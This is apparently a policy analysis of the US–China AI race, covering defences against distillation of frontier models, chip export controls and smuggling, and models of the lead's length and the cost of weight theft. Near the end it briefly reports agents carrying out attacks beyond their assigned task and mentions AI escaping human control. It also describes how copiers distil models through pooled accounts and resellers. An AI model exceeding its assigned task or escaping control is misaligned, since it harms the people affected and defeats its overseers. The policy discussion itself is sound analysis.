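Companies can check who their customers are and look for groups of accounts whose questions follow the same pattern. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which copiers had exploited most often. Much of the burden falls on honest students and small firms. The benefit is uncertain because resellers pool many accounts and replace those that a company closes. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to ASIS International, a House committee reported that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers even after American companies tightened their controls.

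Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of a company's million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that caught 90 of them but also flagged one in every thousand honest accounts would wrongly flag about 1,000 accounts.

Such errors matter more if the company acts in secret. The agencies recommend giving suspected copiers worse answers, for instance with less reasoning, without telling them. They want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. But a business that sends thousands of similar requests may look like a copier, and it could not tell that it was paying for a weaker model. A refusal the customer can appeal would be fairer, although it would alert a real copier.

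Hiding the reasoning does less harm to customers and keeps the most valuable training data from rivals. Most customers only need the answer, and the company can still show them a summary. Researchers lose more, because they study the reasoning to learn how a model reached its answer and whether it was honest. Lambert recalls that early research on reasoning relied on Gemini's reasoning until Google hid it. The protection will weaken over time, since developers can learn from open-weight models that show their reasoning in full.

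Competing companies see different parts of the same campaigns, so they gain by sharing what they find. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing findings through the Frontier Model Forum in April, The Insider reports. The agencies also want cloud companies and resellers to take part, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who would organise this or how the law would protect participants.

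### Restricted release

Restricting who can use a model is the surest defence. A company can keep a new model internal, sell it only to vetted customers, or offer it only inside its own products rather than let any developer connect to it. Each option gives a copier fewer ways to send the model large numbers of questions. For example, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, a copier could not have reached it by opening an ordinary account under a false identity.

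The benefit of delaying releases depends on how much a rival relies on copying. If American companies delayed every release by three months, a rival that only copied would fall about three months further behind, while one that got a quarter of its progress from copying would fall back roughly three weeks. The American companies would lose three months of sales of each new model, and that revenue helps pay for chips and research. A company that delayed alone would achieve even less, because rivals could copy its American competitors' models instead, and it would also lose customers to those competitors.

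Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling developers access to its models, because that business is too important. He may be right about ordinary models. The case for restricting access is much stronger for a model that can do AI research or find serious flaws in software, since a copy would do more harm and the company can profit from using the model itself. Vetted customers could still use such a model, but universities and small firms would probably wait longest for access, and independent researchers would have less chance to find its faults.

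### Sanctions and limits on Chinese models

Company defences do not punish the copier. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls them necessary but insufficient, and Just Security proposes that the government impose increasingly severe penalties in three steps. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. It would then bar American cloud companies from renting the three developers computing power for training, and sanction the people and resellers directly involved. Finally, it would freeze the developers' American assets and cut them off from American business. At each step, it would say what the developers had to do to have the penalties lifted.

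The Entity List has a discouraging record. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu (Z.AI) in January 2025 for helping China's military, and the agencies now accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released in 2026. Because that listing was unrelated to distillation, it was not a fair test of threatening to list companies for copying. But Just Security acknowledges that listed companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks and rented computing power abroad. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's April plans would frighten Chinese developers.

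Harsher sanctions would bring greater risks. China could restrict exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Foreign cloud companies and American businesses that use Chinese models would also suffer. Fedasiuk's rule of punishing large-scale fraud but not the technique itself would limit the damage. Under that rule, the government would also have to show evidence against each company, which it has so far done only in part.

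Some officials and analysts want to go further and keep Chinese models out of American infrastructure. This is a poor response to copying. It would not stop a Chinese developer from questioning Claude, and most Chinese developers would lose little revenue because they earn little from the models they give away. Users who have already downloaded the weights could keep running them. The ban would mainly hurt American companies that use these models because they are cheap. According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 startups urged the US government not to cut off their access. Worries about hidden flaws in Chinese models may justify keeping them out of sensitive systems, whether or not their developers copied anything.

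Distillation also requires chips, because the copier still has to train the student model. Anthropic concludes that export controls therefore limit copying as well as ordinary training. Lambert is much less worried about distillation. He thinks it is almost impossible to stop people from copying through scattered accounts, and that limits on chip sales would do far more.

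## Controlling the supply of chips

A chip is much easier to keep from a rival than a file or an idea. A factory has to make each one, and somebody has to carry it across a border, install it and supply it with electricity. Developers also need newer chips every few years, so a country that depends on smuggling has to keep doing it.

Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced kind. 80,000 Hours reports that the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers also lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory that AI chips need. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and American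 rules have barred its sale to China since December 2024.

### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to export data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. The requirement also covers some weaker chips that have high performance for their area.

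Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that fall just below the limits. The October 2022 rules covered only chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. BIS closed that gap a year later. Nvidia then produced the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, so it is good at running finished models.

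A threshold determines only which sales need permission. BIS can apply a presumption of denial, under which most applications fail, or it can judge each application on its merits. By switching between the two, it can allow or block sales without changing the technical threshold.

American export controls also cover some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign factory that uses American technology needs a licence from BIS for some sales to China. In October 2023 BIS applied this rule to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) needed a licence to supply them. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the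 buyer is in another country.

Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work, because Chinese factories can keep using the machines they already own. But the controls limit what China can ever make for itself. They also depend on the Netherlands and Japan, where several of the main companies that make the machines are based.

### Four years of changing rules

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the October 2022 rules as the biggest shift in American policy on technology exports to China in decades. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration added the "diffusion rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also created worldwide controls on the weights of certain advanced models, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Those controls could have applied to a company that wanted to copy a closed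 model to a foreign data centre, but they would not have stopped theft, since thieves do not apply for licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

President Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, and in July it lifted the restriction. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the much stronger H200, provided the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

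The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Under the rule, a company may ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also keep banned organisations from using the chips remotely.

Reuters reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, US officials approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. It is unclear how many arrived. The Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s to China.

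That month a scandal hardened opinion in Washington. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to several affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese spy, and returned 11 days later. The woman's company, Megaspeed of Singapore, was under investigation over chips that may have gone to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that two of Trump's technology advisers have cast doubt on the claim that she was a spy.

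A new BIS rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on their shipments. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put three further bills into the annual defence act, which Congress had still to pass:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
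- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or count advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines, then apply American controls to foreign toolmakers. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so toolmakers would need permission instead.

Beijing had already denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

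### How large the American advantage is

80,000 Hours puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 16 to 1, which matches a figure from an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* both describe it as a ratio of compute for training models, rather than of all AI chips.

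ServerNews reports that IFP puts all the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips, at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. To have sixteen times as much, the United States would need about 74 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole world had about 22 million at the end of 2025, so the United States is unlikely to have reached 74 million within a year. Measures of the total stock put the American advantage much lower.

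| What is compared | Source | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training models, 2026 | IFP, in Heffernan | About 16 to 1 |
| AI compute delivered to each country since 2022 | Epoch AI | About 7 to 1 |
| Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 | Rhodium Group | 6 or 7 to 1, or 12 to 1 under strict controls |
| New AI compute produced | 80,000 Hours | About 50 to 1 |

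Epoch AI's ratio comes from customs records and estimates of Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China. This method counts chips in the country where they end up, so it misses the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

China's total computing power is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up known shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and rented chips, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI industry needed for its work and got 2.8 million. The agreement may be luck, since the analysts trusted their number only to within a factor of ten.

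The American advantage comes partly from higher spending, not only from export controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud and technology companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Spending seven and a half times as much would put the United States well ahead even if anyone could buy any chip. Still, Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips.

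The effect of the controls is clearer in China's own chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the bottleneck. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory. The Council on Foreign Relations assumes far more Huawei chips than most analysts expect, but still puts Huawei's compute at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

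Chinese chips are also weaker. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to a Hudson Institute analysis by David Feith. Feith places Huawei's Ascend 950PR below the H100, while Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and the H200. Either way, it competes with Nvidia chips from 2022 to 2024. Huawei partly compensates by linking very large numbers of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

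A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Developers who need the chips have been less positive. DeepSeek's chief executive complained in leaked remarks that Huawei could supply less than a tenth of the chips he wanted, and Zhipu has delayed releases. The developers' complaints deserve more weight, because Huawei has an interest in sounding confident, while a developer that admits to a shortage risks worrying its investors.

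### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated this number in two ways. First, they counted the chips that had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, according to indictments and press reports, discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the total for undetected cases. Second, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each probably handled. The median estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, roughly agree, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter is detected.

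Two cases make up about nine tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips, and prosecutors have not proved either in court. In March 2026 they charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China. In what appears to be the same case, staff at a Southeast Asian warehouse showed a US export-control officer who came to check a company's servers dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

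In the other large case, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may have gone to China, though the gap in the inventory does not prove it. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. By contrast, the company Hao Global's plea deal covers only 1,776 H100s.

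Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also compares prices, and calculates that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. That is enough for roughly a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. IFP's estimate that smuggling supplies 22% of China's compute this year gives almost the same number.

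Some chips leave fewer traces in trade data. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to identify university purchases as another route.

Enforcement can help. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. But the high prices that Nanos and colleagues found are from 2026, so expensive servers were still getting through or had moved to other routes. The United States had only eight regional export-control officers worldwide in 2025, including one in Southeast Asia. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress pays for them, Mint reports.

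Better tracking would make their work easier. Nvidia opposed compulsory location checks, but shortly before Huang testified to the Senate in December, it said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act may leave a weakness in the inspections. The version that a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a warehouse that can fake its servers for a scheduled inspection could pass these audits too.

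### Rented chips and stockpiles

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with a finished model, 80,000 Hours reports. IFP estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute this year. It expected this supply to grow from the equivalent of about a million H100s to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

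The new BIS rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The four engineers had rented more than three times the limit, assuming the usual eight chips per server. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

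Chinese developers expect the rule to hurt them. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip into 2027. Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the company's major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of every six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and Zhipu was already behind schedule.

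The rule has some gaps. It exempts systems that recommend videos or products, which companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run alongside their AI research. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Mint reports that people in the industry fear some small operators with only Chinese customers will find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. However, American companies are short of computing power and may rent much of what Chinese companies give up.

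Chinese companies have also bought chips that fall just under the limits. According to 80,000 Hours, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, normally used for games and design, and used them for AI. Stockpiles of foreign memory have also reduced the effect of the controls, but they will run out. Huawei's output in 2026 is therefore higher than it could be without imports.

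### Would selling more chips serve the United States better?

Huang wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. Developers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch to Huawei's, and Washington might one day use that dependence as leverage. Huang and his allies also argue that tighter controls speed up the development of China's own chip industry.

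Some evidence supports the second claim. American Affairs reports that the need to replace American AI chips now drives Chinese work on chipmaking tools. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8% in the coming years, partly because of American restrictions. Controls have also pushed Chinese developers to innovate, according to BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute. In *Two Can Play at That Game*, the blogger Jordamøn (2026) argues that Beijing learned from three years of restrictions not to buy American.

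But Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. And when Washington reopened sales, first of the H20 and then of the H200, Beijing discouraged purchases. Chinese developers still want and depend on Nvidia's chips, as the smuggling shows, but that dependence gives Washington much less leverage if Beijing has decided to end it. Stopping future sales would also leave China with the chips it had already bought.

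The main limit on Huawei's output is a shortage of memory rather than of customers. Keeping Nvidia out of China therefore adds little to that output this year, although Huawei's higher profits could pay for more factories later. This suggests that Huang could make a stronger case than he usually does by arguing for selling chips to China to take business from Huawei while withholding advanced machines and memory.

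The drawback is that China would have more compute in the meantime. If the nearly 900,000 approved chips had all been H200s and had all arrived, they would have added almost a fifth to the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's total. H200s are still useful for frontier work. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to the institute. Sales to China may also leave fewer chips for American buyers. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next.

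Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants the Chinese market back, and Anthropic, a leading supporter of controls, competes with the Chinese developers they hold back.

Rhodium Group modelled the effect of each policy on the compute gap. In its scenario of looser controls, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its scenario of stricter controls, Washington blocks smuggling, foreign renting and H200 sales.

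| American policy | China's chip production | US advantage in 2027 | US advantage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | Grows slowly | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Looser controls | Grows quickly | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | Grows slowly | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Strict controls | Grows quickly | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is right that strict controls would turn slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the United States would be ahead by 5 to 1 in 2030, the same as with looser controls and slow growth, and its advantage in 2027 would have been much larger. On these numbers, his argument must depend on what happens after 2030, when a large Chinese industry could supply the rest of the world. The numbers come from one firm's model, and a wider compute gap gives only a modest lead in months. But they favour strict controls if the next few years matter most. Just Security is more sceptical,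 and argues that controls can delay China but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

Several observations could help settle the dispute. If Chinese companies that can freely buy Nvidia's chips still train their best models on Huawei's, sales are not creating dependence. If Huawei's output rises when its revenue does, even without more foreign memory, controls are helping it to grow. If output rises only when foreign memory arrives, the memory shortage matters more than competition from Nvidia. H200 sales could have shown whether Nvidia wins orders away from Huawei, but Beijing spoiled that test by telling companies to hold off on buying.

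The next good test of the export controls begins in February 2027, when Chinese companies may lose much of their rented compute. If the controls work, Chinese models should fall further behind American models over the following year. American companies are tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, which will make the cause of any slowdown harder to identify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the two measures should affect different releases. Losing distilled data mainly slows updates to existing models, while losing compute slows the large training runs needed for new ones. If updates arrive on time but new models are late, lost compute is the likelier cause.

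## Estimating how long the lead will last and what it buys

American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese ones. By the formula that converts compute into years of progress in methods, that gap equals 2.5 years if methods improve 3x a year, or about 1.5 years if they improve 6x. Yet the best released Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

### Why the lead is so short

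Much of this puzzle comes from forgetting how fast American compute has grown. Suppose it grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for frontier training runs. Two years of growth then multiplies it by 16 (4 × 4), so China has about as much compute now as the United States had two years ago. If China's methods were also two years old, its models would be two years behind. But published papers, leaks, hired staff and China's own inventions keep its methods much more current.

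Assume, generously, that both countries have the same methods. Chinese models then match the American models of the time when American compute, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, was 16 times lower than it is now:

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(c × g)

Here R is the American advantage in compute, c is the yearly growth of American training compute, and g is the yearly improvement in methods. With R = 16, c = 4 and g = 3, the lag is 2.77 ÷ 2.48 = 1.12 years, or about 13 months. This matches the figure in 80,000 Hours, although the researchers who produced it may have calculated it differently.

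The 16-to-1 ratio also compares whole countries, while a single company trains each model. American chips are spread over several companies that repeat much of one another's work and serve many more customers. China's chips are also split among companies, and nobody outside those companies knows the ratio between the best-equipped developer in each country. The estimate below assumes 10 to 1.

| Step | Assumption | Lead in months |
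|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 16 to 1, equal methods, c = 4, g = 3 | 13 |
| Chips divided among companies and users | 10 to 1 between the best-equipped developers | 11 |
| Distillation | Brings Chinese models two months closer | 9 |
| Release dates | American companies hold models back 2.5 months longer | 6.5 |

The third line is the lead in internal models, and the last is the lead in released models. Both agree with the earlier estimates, but the 10 to 1 ratio is a convenient choice. At 5 to 1, the lead in released models would be about three months, and at 16 to 1 it would be about nine. Other combinations of assumptions would fit as well. The estimate does show that the measured lag can be explained without secret theft of weights. It also suggests that American secrecy about methods has so far achieved little, since the estimate works on the assumption that both sides have equally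 good methods.

80,000 Hours reports a larger role for distillation, citing an Institute for Progress estimate that it closes roughly half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two claims are consistent, because a fourfold gain would cut a 16-to-1 disadvantage to 4 to 1 and halve the lag. But that leaves nothing to be explained by the division of chips among companies or the difference in release dates.

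### How long it could last

The lead will last as long as the advantages that produce it, chiefly chips, so Rhodium Group's scenarios for chip policy give a rough forecast. Rhodium's ratios measure something different from the 10 to 1 above, so the next table uses only their proportional changes, treating Rhodium's 7 to 1 as today's position. The table holds distillation at two months and assumes that compute and methods keep improving at the same rates.

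| American chip policy | China's chip production | Internal lead, 2027 | Internal lead, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Grows slowly | 9 months | 7 to 8 months |
| Looser | Grows quickly | 9 months | 5 months |
| Strict | Grows slowly | 12 months | 13 months |
| Strict | Grows quickly | 12 months | 7 to 8 months |

The United States is still ahead in 2030 in all four cases, though in the worst one its public lead would be only two or three months. The 2027 figures are too early to reflect new chip rules, which take time to affect finished models. It is also doubtful that American compute will keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. If it only doubled each year, a 10-to-1 advantage would give a lead of about 15 months instead of 11, before accounting for distillation, but each month would represent less progress.

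Anthropic is more hopeful. According to gu-log (2026), a personal blog, the company thinks the United States and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they close the loopholes on compute and deter distillation. On these numbers, a 12-month lead is achievable, but a 24-month lead would require China to be two years behind in methods as well as compute, with no help from distillation. That would mean very few leaks and hardly any Chinese inventions, which is hard to believe given DeepSeek's record.

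### What a theft would cost

None of this allows for a theft of weights. Take a lead of six months, and suppose that a spy copies the best American model and China needs a month to get it running. The lead falls to one month. The thief has gained a model but no chips or researchers, so he should gradually fall behind again. If China then advances at 80% of American speed, the United States regains 0.2 months of lead every month:

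months to recover = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25

The answer depends heavily on the 80% figure, which is invented. At 50% the recovery takes ten months, and at 95% it takes more than eight years. A spy with lasting access could keep the lead at about one month indefinitely.

Security that slows American research by 10% shortens the lead by 1.2 months a year if China keeps its pace. If a theft would shorten the lead by five months, security that fully prevents it is worth the delay only when the yearly chance of theft exceeds 1.2 ÷ 5, or 24%. Security that only makes theft less likely must lower that chance by more than 24 percentage points, so cutting it from 30% to 10% would not be enough. The last column below applies to an internal model whose theft would reduce a nine-month lead to one month.

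| Slowdown from security | Lead lost per year | Required cut in the yearly chance of theft, if theft costs 5 months | The same, if theft costs 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 5 points | 3 points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 12 points | 8 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 24 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 48 points | 30 points |

This comparison is crude, and its omissions weaken the case for security in some ways and strengthen it in others. The damage from a theft fades over 25 months in the example, while a permanent slowdown keeps reducing the lead every year. But China learns from American models, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If a quarter of Chinese progress depends on American progress, the 10% slowdown reduces the lead by 0.9 months a year and the threshold falls to 18%. Security also has benefits that aren't measured in months of lead. It keeps weights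 from terrorists and other governments, and Aschenbrenner counts it as the first line of defence against an AI system that its own developer cannot control.

He claims in Situational Awareness that 90% of full speed is better than losing everything. By these figures, he is right if theft is certain without the extra security and impossible with it, because losing 1.2 months is better than losing five. But private companies' security may not stop China, as his own expert warned, so slowing down by 10% might reduce the risk only modestly. "Losing everything" is also too pessimistic. In the estimate above, China already has methods as good as America's and is still nine months behind because it has fewer chips.

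Aschenbrenner has a better argument about timing. He expects Washington to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thinks companies would lose far more speed by introducing extreme measures all at once than by tightening security in stages. That favours starting now with measures that slow development by 1% or 2%, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights. These are worthwhile even if they prevent very little theft. Measures that slow development by 10% are hard to justify for a model the company is about to sell anyway, but they make more sense for an internal model that could help build its successor.

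### Theft of an automated researcher

In the theft example, China's progress after the theft depends on its chips and researchers. If the stolen model could do AI research by itself, China would be much less limited by its number of researchers, which is why Aschenbrenner thought the theft of such a model would wipe out any American lead.

Chips would still matter, because they limit how many automated researchers a thief could run. Suppose that automation makes American research five times as fast, and that research speed rises with the cube root of compute, so that eight times as many chips double it. With a sixteenth of the compute, China would do research at about twice today's speed after a theft, and at today's speed without one. The table starts with a lead of six months if there is no theft and one month if there is, and measures the gap in months of progress at today's pace.

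| After six months | No theft | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| The United States carries on | 30 months ahead | 19 months ahead |
| The United States pauses | Level | 11 months behind |

So the lead could survive the theft if the United States keeps its chips and doesn't pause. But the theft removes the option of stopping to check whether the new systems are safe. Aschenbrenner likewise warned that China might skip precautions and that the United States would then have to race as well. The cube root is a guess, though, and if having few chips is less of a handicap than assumed, the thief would do better.

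According to an Anthropic report summarised by Fudan University, the length of task that AI models can handle has been doubling about every four months, from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours. Anthropic also claimed that Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a test of code optimisation. If the doubling continued, it would take about 15 months for models to go from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working month. But long test tasks usually have a clear goal and a way to check the result, while researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running.

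In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress reads the letter as including the claim that companies are close to fully automating this research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation but are less sure how much it would speed up AI progress. Their caution is sensible, because experiments need compute no matter how many automated researchers a company has, and much of the evidence comes from companies reporting on their own models.

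Nobody has publicly shown a model that can run a frontier company's research without people. Waiting for one before starting the security work would still be a mistake, because a highly secure data centre takes years to build. According to Aschenbrenner, a country that starts too late can either press ahead and risk handing the system to China, or wait for the security work and risk losing its lead.

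### Spending the lead on caution

If Chinese models can find the same software flaws six months after American ones, the lead gives American companies six months to repair them. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Treasury secretary similarly argues for keeping the lead, calling it the best defence against Chinese models that hackers already use. But the extra months help little if hospitals and water companies don't install the repairs.

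The more ambitious use of the lead is to slow down. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by devoting much of its compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities because work on risks could not keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that went beyond their assigned task. He thought spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

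His plan starts with placing outside evaluators in each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. He does not want anyone to stop training models, and he insists that China must not take the lead.

Those conditions are hard to reconcile with a nine-month lead. If China keeps its pace, every month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, whether the companies stop or just slow down. At three-quarters of full speed, they would use up the lead in three years and gain nine months of extra time. If a quarter of China's progress depends on American progress, the same lead allows a 12-month delay. A two-year delay would require a share above 60%, a much longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. This is probably why Amodei supports chip controls and measures against distillation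 alongside the slowdown.

80,000 Hours makes the related point that Washington has some control over how fast China moves, because China keeps up largely by using American chips and the answers of American models. It is responding to people who say the United States cannot slow down because China won't. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson from similar numbers. He put the lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts", though he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

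The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump did not, and Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* his view that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the country cannot afford to lose its advantage. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as a way to hold China back and keep it out of AI governance, a charge that was easier to make because Amodei supports chip controls.

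### Racing, sabotage and restraint

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, the side that is behind has a strong motive to attack before that happens. If the technology could escape human control, a close race gives both sides less time to prevent it. A race could also concentrate power at home and damage the democracy it was meant to protect.

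They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it doubts the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A table of invented scores for the United States illustrates the difference, with higher scores being better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
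| The United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

With these scores, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections that make it more confident of this could therefore change its choice. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better however likely China was to hold back. The dispute depends on whether the winner could control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman think a racing winner probably could not. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about a country with a comfortable lead, and calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

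In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how much a lead is worth. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter, and how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The second question is harder for supporters of a long lead, because Beijing might see a three-year lead as a threat it could not allow, while a three-month lead may be too short to use.

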